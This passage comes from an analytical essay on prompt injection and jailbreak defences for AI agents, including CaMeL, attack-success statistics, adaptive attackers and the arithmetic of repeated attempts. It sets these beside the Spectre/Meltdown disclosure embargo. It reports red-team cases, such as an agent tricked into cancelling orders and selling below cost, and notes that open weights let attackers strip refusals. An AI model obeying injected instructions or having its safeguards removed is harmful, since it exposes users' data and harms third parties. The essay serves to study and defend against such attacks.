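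An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own. The second model would then return the wrong address, but the interpreter would block the message or ask the user about it. The notes cannot add a step to the program, because they were never in the input of the model that wrote it.

In AgentDojo, a standard set of everyday agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Someone also has to write the policies, and if they require approval too often, users will get into the habit of clicking yes. CaMeL doesn't check whether the text an agent reads is true, so if an attacker changes a figure in a report, the agent may pass on the wrong number.

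OpenAI has added a narrower safeguard, Safe Url, to several products. According to Blockchain News, it detects when an agent is about to send data from a conversation to an outside party. It shows the user the exact data and requires confirmation, or it blocks the transfer.

A boundary helps only if it enforces the right rule. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI-run vending machine in its own office, and GPT-Red got the agent to cancel another customer's order and to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, the lowest price allowed. If ordinary software enforced that minimum, the software worked as designed, but the minimum was too low to prevent the loss. A rule against selling below cost, enforced the same way, would have prevented it however persuasive the injection was.

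OpenAI also gives its agents a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. In deliberately difficult office tasks, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0 percent to 7.4 percent. But the model receives the policy as text, so, like any other instruction, it is not an isolation boundary.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence can stop attacks that predate it and still fail against attacks designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using several kinds of automated search and human testers to tailor attacks to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

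Results also depend on how capable the attacker is. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, in which attackers put malicious instructions in material the agent reads. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's test environment and compared human attacks on GPT-5.1 with GPT-Red's. The humans succeeded in 13 percent of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84 percent. Anyone relying on the human result would have badly underestimated the model's weakness.

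Giving a jailbreaker more turns can have a similar effect. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that when an outside company, Promptfoo, tested GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and 78.5 percent in multi-turn conversations.

#### More attacks, weaker training

In November 2026, researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found a problem with how developers collect attacks for training. According to Zorz, they ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent and produced 4,282.

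The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that were in neither collection. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The most effective of the three attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

They attribute the difference at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick with different wording. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns little about other tricks. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

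The result compares two trained models and doesn't show that training made either of them weaker than the original model. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on all of them against the original model, so even the less effective training probably helped. The difference of eight tasks could also be partly chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

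*PIPETTE* (2026) sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a technique it has not used before. It also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Two small models trained this way failed less than half a percent of the time on average against ready-made attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks. The protection did not come from giving up on tasks, since the trained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95 percent against 61.86 percent.

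Repetition may be less of a problem for GPT-Red, because its defenders learn during the contest and a repeated trick soon stops earning rewards. But outsiders can't easily check this for any company's attack model. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, points out that Google's testing of Gemini 4 rewards new techniques without any published list of techniques or figures for how many it covers. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a company's count of successful attacks about how widely it has searched.

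### The gains reported in 2026

Despite these doubts, the best models improved a great deal in 2026, both in outside tests and in OpenAI's own. The table gives attack success rates for two OpenAI models released within months of each other.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's direct injections, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
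| Gray Swan's indirect injections, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | 33.3% | 7.6% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, drew its 1,810 attacks from its competitions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds injections to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. On that benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 2.4 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 10.0 percent. PromptArmor, a security company, has an interest in attacks that work, while OpenAI has an interest in defences that work, so the large improvement they both found is more credible.

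OpenAI also tested Astra as the basis of dots, its always-on agents, which read email without being asked. In one test, OpenAI mixed 16,600 malicious emails written by GPT-Red with twice as many harmless ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. In another, GPT-Red refined individual emails in 100 separate chains of attempts, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

A clean result like this limits the risk but does not show that it is zero. Attempts within a chain are closely related, so it is safer to count the 100 chains as separate tests than the 2,638 attempts. If 3 percent of such chains would succeed in the long run, a set of 100 would still contain no successes about one time in 20. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information, and OpenAI changed the confirmation policy to address them. OpenAI acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain and judged the release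 appropriate "given the conditions required to exploit them". Intel reasoned similarly when it decided that the 2026 attack on return prediction needed no new mitigation.

Astra also refused more jailbreak attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a fixed set of attacks, it refused 98.2 percent of the most severe biology requests and 91.5 percent of the cybersecurity requests, compared with 10.3 and 59.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other models had written those prompts to beat OpenAI's earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in the training, which makes Astra's score more convincing. These tests covered the model without its production classifiers. OpenAI still calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models".

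### From one attempt to a hundred

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resists 97.13 percent of indirect injections, a figure taken from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's October system card. Even at that rate, an attacker could still succeed by sending multiple emails.

If 97.13 percent of attempts fail, 2.87 percent succeed. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with that same chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9713 to the 100th power, or about 0.054, so the chance of at least one success is about 95 percent. For Astra, whose attack success rate in OpenAI's September card is 0.21 percent, the same calculation gives 19 percent after 100 attempts and 88 percent after 1,000.

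Both assumptions behind this calculation are doubtful, starting with independence. OpenAI's score is an average over many attacks and situations. At one extreme, every attack might have a 2.87 percent chance of working; at the other, attacks might always work in 2.87 percent of situations and never work in the rest. In the second case, an attacker who tried 100 times in a single situation would still have a 2.87 percent chance of success, while one who tried 100 different situations would again have about a 95 percent chance.

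SuperAlign, a blog on AI safety, summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a desktop computer. Without safeguards, a single prompt injection succeeded about 18 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded nearly 80 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that rate. With safeguards, at least one of 200 still succeeded more than 50 percent of the time. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a single score for a model can hide large differences between its uses.

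The other assumption is that future attacks will resemble the test set. *AutoPI* reports that most injection benchmarks for agents use a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can study the defence, discard whatever fails and concentrate on the most promising approach. Fixed tests also become too easy. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them, even though GPT-Red was still finding attacks that worked.

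The two assumptions can make the formula's estimates too high or too low. Applied to OpenAI's own rates for indirect injection, the formula gives a 44 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol, and a 3 percent chance against Astra. Gray Swan's estimates were 27.0 and 8.5 percent, so the formula's result was too high for Sol and too low for Astra. An exact match was unlikely because Gray Swan used different attacks and tested Astra with safeguards switched on.

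TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these rates don't measure a particular company's chance of a breach. That chance also depends on how many people attack, what the agent can reach and whether anyone notices the failed attempts. The NCSC advises organisations to watch their logs for failed tool calls, which could reveal an attacker at the tenth attempt instead of the hundredth.

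Developers can make their scores more useful by reporting how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported this, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3. OpenAI's September card improved on its earlier reporting by including Gray Swan's estimates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

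### Blocking a path or lowering a probability

Separate page tables stop the original Meltdown attack every time, so an attacker gains nothing by trying again. Training a language model to resist attacks only lowers the probability that a given text will work, and the attacker can keep changing the text.

Some processor defences are also probabilistic. Trujillo and Yan bypassed AMD's Safe RET by repeating an interrupt that usually missed its target. But they knew which few instructions were exposed, so AMD knew what to protect. When a model resists 99.79 percent of injections, nobody can identify the part of it that lets the other 0.21 percent through.

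Boundaries enforced outside the language model are the closest counterpart to process isolation in Chrome, which leaves little worth stealing within a hostile script's reach. CaMeL similarly assumes that the model reading untrusted text may be completely fooled, and gives that model no tools to misuse. In both cases, defenders don't have to predict every attack on the weak component.

The boundary restricts an agent more than a browser. Chrome uses more memory to separate websites, but the websites still work. An agent behind a boundary loses some abilities, because users often want it to act on what it reads. If someone asks an assistant to do whatever the landlord's latest email requires, the main model can't write the program in advance. CaMeL has to refuse the task, ask the user to approve the steps or give up part of its guarantee.

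Boundaries of this kind protect data and actions, so they do little against jailbreaks, where the harm usually comes from the answer itself. A company that runs its own model can still limit who uses it and how often. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity and biology capabilities for vetted users, and it can restrict or suspend accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. These controls work outside the model. They reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets, which matters when repeated attempts raise the chance of success, but they don't make any single attempt less likely to succeed.

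### Replacement and cost

Companies replace hosted models, which run on the developer's own servers, much faster than people replace processors. According to OpenAI's update notice *GPT-5.6* (2026), new models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT from 6 August. GPT-6 Astra's system card followed on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eleven weeks later, on 17 November. Users did not have to install anything. OpenAI can also patch a product between releases. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used automated attacks to find and repair weaknesses in its browser agent.

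Even so, a replacement does not always reach every product at once. After the August update, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its ChatGPT Work product still used the July versions of GPT-5.6. A researcher who reports a flaw in "GPT-5.6" may therefore need to find out which of two models has it.

New processors removed the original Meltdown flaw, so anyone who bought one got a fix. New language models have so far, at best, lowered the attack success rate. OpenAI says that each of its models since GPT-5.3 has been more robust than the one before, but every release has still had the flaw. A later model can also be more vulnerable. On PromptArmor's benchmark, attacks succeeded in 31.4 percent of cases against Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and in 50.0 percent against its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

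Anyone can also download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer can publish improved weights but cannot recall the old ones or make anybody switch. In this respect a downloaded model is like a processor already in someone's computer, but it is harder to protect. Intel could at least change the behaviour of existing chips through microcode, and operating systems delivered those updates to most owners automatically.

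People who run downloaded models have good reason to protect them against prompt injection, since their own data is at risk. They can add classifiers and boundaries, or switch to a newer model. With jailbreaks, the person running the model may be the attacker, who can ignore every update, remove the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing. The attacker can also use the weights to search for suffixes that may jailbreak hosted models, as Zou and colleagues did.

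Different people bear the burden of mitigation in each case. After Meltdown and Spectre, computer owners had slower machines, and operating-system and browser developers had to do years of engineering work, although they had not designed the chips. With hosted models, the developer pays for adversarial training and monitoring, at least at first, and may pass the expense on in its prices. Users face wrongful refusals and requests for confirmation. Businesses that build on the model must check that their own software still works each time the developer changes it.

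Whoever runs a downloaded model pays for nearly all the protection and may decide it isn't worth the money. A company that doesn't pay for protection against prompt injection risks its own data and its customers'. Someone who removes the protections against jailbreaks usually risks very little, because jailbreaks mostly harm strangers.

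## The 2017 embargo and why it ended early

The first processor mitigations took months to prepare, and the companies working on them kept Spectre and Meltdown secret during that time. They planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, 222 days after the first report, but published six days early, on 3 January. Large cloud companies used the months before publication to protect their customers, while many smaller competitors first heard of the flaws from the news.

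### From the first report to publication

Horn worked for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for undiscovered security flaws. The team reported Spectre, but not Meltdown, to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Horn explains that the team had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly but thought it unlikely. They tested the idea later and reported Meltdown before the end of July.

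Project Zero did not tell the rest of Google about the flaws. It informs only the companies responsible for a flaw, partly to avoid accusations that it favours its own employer. SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018) reports that Project Zero wrote, about a third of the way through its email, that it had told nobody else, including Google, and that the chip companies were now responsible for telling whoever needed to know. The chip companies missed that passage. They told Microsoft and others but assumed Google already knew. Matt Linton, an engineer on Google's incident response team, found out in mid-July, 45 days after the report.

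Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, which would have meant publishing on 30 August. According to Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*, Google extended the deadline twice, first to 3 January and then to 9 January, the date of Microsoft's monthly security updates.

More companies joined as the work went on. The table shows when some of them learned of the flaws. Its dates come from the Taipei Times (2018), Kim's *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018), SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018), and Edge's *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (2018).

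| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| By 11 June | Companies that design their own chips to Arm's architecture |
| Soon after the first report | Microsoft |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team |
| Around late October | Maintainers of the Linux kernel |
| End of November | Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux |
| Around Christmas | Developers of the BSD family of free operating systems |
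| 3 January 2018 | The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CERT/CC and many smaller cloud companies |

Arm also waited until January to tell companies that manufacture its finished designs. Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, said these companies did not need to create their own mitigations because Arm could supply them.

### Intel's case for secrecy

In January 2018, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked seven companies to explain the embargo. Intel (2018) replied that it had followed normal practice by having a small group develop the mitigations and a larger group then test and install them. Intel argued that telling anyone else would probably not have produced defences sooner but would have made a leak more likely.

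Intel did not set out its argument as a list, but it depends on five premises:

1. Attackers don't know about the flaw and won't soon find it.
2. The delay produces a defence.
3. The people who have to act are few and easy to identify.
4. Preparing the defence doesn't reveal the flaw.
5. Everyone can release the defence at the same time, and users are safer as a result.

The events of 2017 support some of these much better than others.

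### Whether attackers would have found the flaws

Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. This was weak evidence that nobody had, because such attacks are hard to notice. Kim testified that Arm has no way to detect them. At a conference panel in January 2018, Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux news site LWN, mentioned rumours that the flaws had been on sale before publication, but offered no evidence.

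At least ten people, in several separate groups, helped discover the flaws. The security researcher Anders Fogh, who came close to finding Meltdown himself, doesn't think the overlap was a coincidence. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), he compares processor research to mapping unknown territory, where everyone starts from the same published map and so tends to explore the same gaps.

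By the end of 2016, researchers knew most of what they needed to discover Meltdown. They had studied timing attacks on caches since about 2005. In 2013, Hund, Willems and Holz showed that when an ordinary program tries to read kernel memory, the processor carries out much of the access before blocking it. Their attack revealed the layout of kernel memory but not its contents. In 2016, other researchers found that branch prediction leaked information too. Fogh connected this work with speculative execution around the end of that year.

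Fogh then had trouble convincing others of the idea, and was not convinced himself. In March 2017 he suggested it to researchers at Graz University of Technology, who had little time and doubted that it would work. When Fogh had raised the subject in 2016, one of them, Michael Schwarz, had said that Intel could not have made so serious a mistake. Fogh tried the attack alone in July without success and described the attempt on his blog on 28 July.

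In late November, Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer at the German company Cyberus Technology, discussed that post with friends over dinner. He went home and had a working attack by two in the morning. The Graz team got one working on 3 December. Both groups reported to Intel at about the same time and heard nothing for more than a week. On 13 December, Intel told them that Horn and others had already reported the flaws.

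The embargo influenced at least one of these discoveries. The Graz researchers changed their minds partly because they saw engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft working surprisingly hard on a Linux patch. But Horn reported Spectre before Fogh published anything about his attempt, and Fogh had the main idea months before the companies began work.

In June 2017 it was reasonable to expect the secret to last, because the flaws had gone unnoticed for about two decades and leading experts did not believe they existed even when a colleague suggested where to look. It was no longer reasonable by December, when Prescher had found Meltdown in one night with only a public blog post as a guide. A government or criminal group with skilled staff could have done the same.

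### What the delay produced

By mid-2017, the Graz team had already built most of the defence against Meltdown for a different purpose. The kernel keeps its code and data at random locations so that attackers can't easily find them, but several known attacks revealed those locations. The team's patch, KAISER, stopped these attacks by separating the kernel's page tables from those of ordinary programs. This separation also stops Meltdown, although the team did not know that yet. Companies in the embargo therefore had to adapt, test and install an existing defence.

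Mitigating Spectre required new ideas, and secrecy slowed companies in sharing them. For the first five months, companies mostly dealt with the chip makers separately. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat said that chip makers rarely talk to one another and "don't like to share information". Linton said that until November "we were all afraid to talk to one another". The effort did not include web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the others that it had built a working attack on browsers.

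In early November, chip makers, researchers and a few other companies finally met in person. Eric Doerr of Microsoft called the meeting a turning point, after which collaboration increased by "an order of magnitude". He was astonished that Paul Turner of Google had explained to competitors how retpolines, Turner's defence against variant 2, worked. Corbet wanted to know what had happened in the roughly three months before Linux developers became involved. If most of the useful cooperation came in the last ten weeks, a better organised group might have needed an embargo much shorter than seven months.

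Kees Cook, who works on Linux security at Google, gave the best argument for the delay. He said that if the news had come out in July, nobody would have had a fix for months. His argument is convincing for the large operating systems, where developers had to change some of the most delicate code in the kernel.

Some early updates caused new faults, and Corbet said that some of the Spectre patches did not do what their developers said they did. A longer embargo might have improved the patches, but it would not have ended the problem. Kocher, who compared the discovery to "peeling the lid off the can of worms", predicted at the time that there would be more variations and more patches.

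### Who had to act

An embargo is easiest to run when one company can repair the flaw and everyone else only has to install the update. Manion describes two harder cases, one in which many vendors must each make changes and another in which one vendor's repair has to pass through several others before it reaches users. Spectre and Meltdown involved both, since the three chip makers needed separate mitigations and many other companies had to build on those mitigations.

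Doerr estimated that thousands of people worked on the flaws. Soon after publication, the discoverers' website listed patches or advice from 26 companies, according to SearchSecurity's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*. Many people therefore had to act, and the companies in charge had difficulty identifying them.

Participants also differed on whom to include. Linton favoured objective criteria, such as whether somebody maintained an operating system or wrote software that interacted directly with speculative execution. Robinson wanted to include anyone who could "add value". He said he had to be very vocal to bring in other Linux companies, even though they helped develop the fixes.

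#### The BSD projects

The BSD developers had about eleven days' notice, over Christmas, before the news broke. Benno Rice of FreeBSD, the best known of these systems, said its developers had relationships with many of the companies involved and that he did not suspect malice. But volunteer projects usually lack the commercial contracts that would give them early notice.

Manion says a coordinator sometimes leaves out a vendor whose own policy would lead it to publish too soon. He gives the example of KRACK, a group of Wi-Fi flaws made public in October 2017, and says the same concern may also have been a reason for leaving vendors out with Spectre and Meltdown.

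The BSD case weakens Intel's claim that telling more companies would not have produced defences sooner. FreeBSD has its own kernel, so its developers had to write their own changes and could not start until they knew about the flaws. Telling them in October would have helped FreeBSD users, though not Windows users.

#### Smaller cloud companies

Cloud companies were among the most exposed, because their customers share machines. The largest were part of the embargo, and Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* describes how some others coped. Bryan Cantrill of Joyent, a cloud company owned by Samsung, complained that competitors had "a six-month head start". DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January, and Rackspace had several teams working on one.

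Divio, the website host that employed Katie McLaughlin, had no warning. When the news broke, Divio switched off much of its system, which kept customers' sites online but prevented anyone from changing them. McLaughlin said that "no one died" but doubted whether larger services could take the same step.

The security executive Dave Aitel defended Intel's decision to tell only a few large companies, arguing that each extra participant could leak the news. By this reasoning, telling the companies with the most customers protected the most people for a given risk of a leak. Corbet objected that this policy also gives big companies a commercial advantage. A customer who wanted early protection from the next processor flaw would have a good reason to leave a small provider for Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

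### How the patches revealed Meltdown

Linux developers discuss and publish kernel changes in the open. Schneier points out in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* that secrecy is harder when many companies have to customise and distribute a patch. With Linux, anyone could also read the patch before the announcement.

The developers had a cover story for separating the page tables. KAISER did protect the kernel's random memory layout, so they could present the change as a stronger version of that defence. They also removed revealing comments from the code. But the patch slowed machines too much for the story to be convincing. Few people would accept a slowdown of up to 30 percent to hide the kernel's layout, and in one Amazon test some operations took about 400 percent longer.

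Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, normally resists changes that slow the kernel down, but this time he accepted them. Cook described how outsiders reacted: "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong". *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months* (Willison, 2018) quotes one observer who thought the patch looked like the work of people "under pressure from a deadline". Microsoft was making a similar change in test versions of Windows, which gave observers another clue.

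Over Christmas, the AMD engineer Tom Lendacky wrote to the Linux mailing list that AMD's processors did not need the patch, because their design does not allow memory references, "including speculative references", to reach data that a program has no permission to read. Readers could infer that Intel's processors probably did allow such speculative reads.

On 1 January, a software developer published a widely shared post about an embargoed flaw in Intel's processors. The next day, The Register published *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018). Its reporters combined Lendacky's message, the patches and Fogh's July post, and correctly guessed that Intel chips could start using forbidden data before checking permission. According to an update to the article on 3 January, a PhD student in Amsterdam had by then written a program that read kernel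 memory.

Jake Williams, a security consultant and former US National Security Agency employee, said AMD "basically drew a roadmap" to the flaws, either deliberately or through very careless wording. He was right about the effect, but AMD had an ordinary reason to seek an exemption from the patch, which would have slowed its customers' computers without protecting them further. Leaving out the word "speculative" would have removed the best clue, but the exemption would still have shown that the problem was in Intel's hardware, because a shared patch has to specify which chips need it.

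The developers had no cover story for Spectre. Cook said that any mention of speculative execution would more or less reveal the secret, so they had to write those patches in private. Corbet thought the patches were in such poor condition because far fewer people had checked them. The Register's story described only Meltdown, so private development did keep Spectre secret until the companies announced it.

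### The announcement

By 2 January only some defences were ready. The companies spent a day and a night trying to agree on what to say. Intel issued its statement at noon California time on 3 January and held a conference call two hours later. Shortly before the call, AMD said in its own statement that its products were at little or no risk. A person familiar with the events told Bloomberg (in a report reprinted by the Taipei Times) that Intel had stopped consulting its partners in the final hours.

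Companies with early notice generally did well. Microsoft, Google and Amazon soon announced that their cloud customers were largely protected. Apple had included a defence in an earlier update to macOS. Intel was therefore right to tell Congress that significant mitigations were already in place. Manion also credits the large software and service companies with protecting many users at once.

Everyone else had to work out what had happened. DHS first directed people to an advisory that said only replacing the processor would completely remove the flaws. This was accurate, but few people could replace their processors, and there were hardly any safe ones to buy. DHS soon told people to install the updates instead. Manion adds that organisations taken by surprise put a lot of effort into Spectre and Meltdown that might have gone to more urgent security problems.

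The six days lost to the leak would have helped some companies. Microsoft had scheduled its Windows updates for 9 January and a restart of its cloud machines for the next day. But most of the unfairness came from the plan, because nobody had intended to tell the smaller cloud companies before the announcement. They would have had the same problem on 9 January.

Cook similarly thought that the embargo itself had been fairly successful and that the real failure was in deciding whom to notify.

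### Chinese companies and US agencies

The most heated political dispute was over Chinese companies learning of the flaws before the US government. Intel told the computer maker Lenovo before the announcement, and a person familiar with the cloud company Alibaba said it also knew. The Senate Commerce Committee later confirmed that the telecommunications company Huawei had advance notice too. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from news reports on 3 January. Rob Joyce, the White House's senior cybersecurity official, said the NSA had not known about them either.

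According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, all seven companies questioned by the House said they had not told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the emergency response team at DHS, about the flaws before publication. In February the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) began its own inquiry, asking companies whether they had contacted any US or foreign agency and whether they could detect attacks.

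Senator John Thune, the committee's chairman, announced the results at a hearing on 11 July. Of the companies that replied, only IBM said it had contacted the US government before 3 January (MeriTalk, 2018). MeriTalk adds that Arm had too, but Kim's written testimony contradicts this. Arm gave the government advance notice of variant 4, in 2018, but not of the original three variants. Thune also said no vendor had asked CERT/CC to help with coordination.

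#### The companies' reasons

Intel said it had intended to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but the leak came first. Intel also argued that earlier notice would have achieved little. For example, it considered the risk to power stations and factories low because they mostly use control systems that don't run outsiders' programs. Telling their operators would not have helped anyone develop mitigations faster.

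Kim told the senators that Arm had not informed officials because the flaws were so complex and the situation was "a very, very unprecedented event". Manion said some vendors also mentioned fairness. A company with customers worldwide has to decide which governments to tell, and those governments may also be its customers and regulators.

#### The senators' objections

Senator Bill Nelson called it "totally unacceptable" that Intel had told its customers, some of them Chinese, about the flaws long before it told the US government (Bay News 9, 2018). Senator John Thune called the failures to notify "a big mistake", according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. He also thought Intel should have come to the hearing, which it had declined to attend.

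The senators worried that China's government could have used the flaws for spying while American agencies had no defence. Williams thought it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew, because it routinely monitors such communications. Alibaba called the idea that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said a confidentiality agreement protected the information. The security researchers who raised the concern had no evidence of misuse.

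Andrew Huang, a hardware designer on the January panel, thought that governments with strong intelligence services had probably learned of the flaws about when the companies did, by monitoring the channels the companies used. If so, the embargo was least effective against the most capable attackers. Huang concluded that the companies should have worked on the flaws openly with everyone who could help. That would also have informed criminals who couldn't monitor those channels.

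Intel's policy was to tell companies that could protect users. That explains why it told Lenovo, which makes computers with Intel chips and had advice ready for its customers on 3 January. But the same policy was a reason to tell DHS, whose job includes advising the public about such flaws. The agency's first advice was poor, and a few days' preparation could have improved it. Cantrill could not understand why CERT was not the companies' "first stop".

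The senators disagreed about what to do. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reports that Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's suppliers to notify DHS promptly. Cory Gardner preferred to use the government's purchasing power. In 2017 he had co-sponsored a bill on the security of connected devices that federal agencies buy, and Congress passed a later version in 2020. Thune hoped the industry would change its practice without a new law. Manion agreed, and said he was "stumped" about why the companies had not informed the government.

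### CERT/CC's assessment

In his written testimony, Manion called the process "reasonably successful," noting that competitors had cooperated and that most of their decisions followed accepted practice. He criticized them for focusing too much on preventing a leak and too little on preparing the people who would have to respond to one.

CERT/CC usually tells more vendors than Intel and its partners did, and accepts the greater risk of a leak. Manion knew of only a few leaks from organisations that CERT/CC had notified in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, and of none from US-CERT. That record weakens the argument that government agencies cannot keep a secret, although few of those cases would have been as valuable to a spy as Meltdown.

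He also concluded that cases involving more organisations need shorter embargoes. Suppose, for example, that each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the news in any given week. The chance that ten organisations all keep the secret for 30 weeks is 0.999 to the power of 300, or 74 percent. For 100 organisations, it is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or 5 percent. With 100 organisations, the embargo could last only three weeks to have the same 74 percent chance of holding.

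The 2017 leak came mostly from work that had to be done in public, and the risk of a leak grew as the patches neared completion. Manion noted that information began to appear in November, and he thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large.

Three weeks would not have been enough to develop the Spectre mitigations, so the best approach is to tell people about such flaws in stages. A small group works on the defence for months, and a much larger group then gets a few weeks to adapt and install it. The companies partly followed this pattern, but they started the last stage too late and included too few people in it.

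The early disclosure also upset plans to warn governments. Through one of its programmes, Microsoft tells qualified governments about flaws five days before publication. The announcement was planned for 9 January, so that notice would have gone out on 4 January, a day after the flaws became public. Intel's planned briefings failed for the same reason. A warning scheduled for the final week of an embargo gives no protection if the flaws leak before then.

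Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, later sent CERT/CC a letter in which they complained about imprecise language and warned that late notice can "significantly increase the risks" for companies that must test patches extensively before using them. The letter is quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*.

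Manion did not think a single worldwide coordinator could handle every such case. He suggested a more formal network of national response teams that would agree to respect embargoes, or independent organisations for vendors that distrust governments. Either could have represented the BSD projects and smaller cloud companies.

### Changes since 2018

Companies changed how they handled disclosure before most of the rules changed. According to Thune, several told the US government about variant 4 more than a month before it was made public in May 2018. Arm sent its chief architect from Cambridge to Washington to brief DHS, and gave affected manufacturers about a month to prepare. Robinson said that communication between vendors had also improved, though not dramatically.

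In 2019, the Linux developers adopted a written process for embargoed hardware flaws. A chip maker now contacts a hardware security team, which sets up an encrypted mailing list for that flaw and brings in the developers whose help it needs. The team does not sign confidentiality agreements, because it is not a formal organisation, but its members agree to follow the process. The process lets chip makers involve kernel developers early and gives those developers a private place to review one another's patches, which they lacked when they wrote the first Spectre mitigations.

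In June 2017, just as the embargo began, FIRST (an international association of security response teams) published guidelines for handling flaws that affect many vendors. It revised them in 2020. The guidelines advise vendors to establish contacts before they need them, plan for an early leak and use a coordinator when a case is too complex to manage alone. They are voluntary, so a chip maker can still decide whom to tell.

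Since 1 September 2021, Chinese law has required companies that learn of a security flaw in one of their products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Later that year, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months. An Alibaba engineer had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, and told the software's developers, but the company had not promptly told the ministry.

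If Intel gave Lenovo the same kind of warning today, Lenovo would probably have to inform the Chinese government within two days. In 2018 the senators could only suspect that such information would reach the government. A company that shares an embargoed flaw with a Chinese manufacturer now has to assume the government will learn of it, but withholding the information leaves the manufacturer's customers unprotected.

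The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report a flaw when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They must send a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available.

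These duties would not have applied to Spectre and Meltdown in 2017, because the companies knew of no attacks and a researcher's demonstration is not active exploitation. The EU rule therefore allows a long embargo on a flaw that only researchers are known to have used. A company that cannot detect attacks may also never learn that it has anything to report.

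## Whether an embargo suits a class-wide flaw in language models

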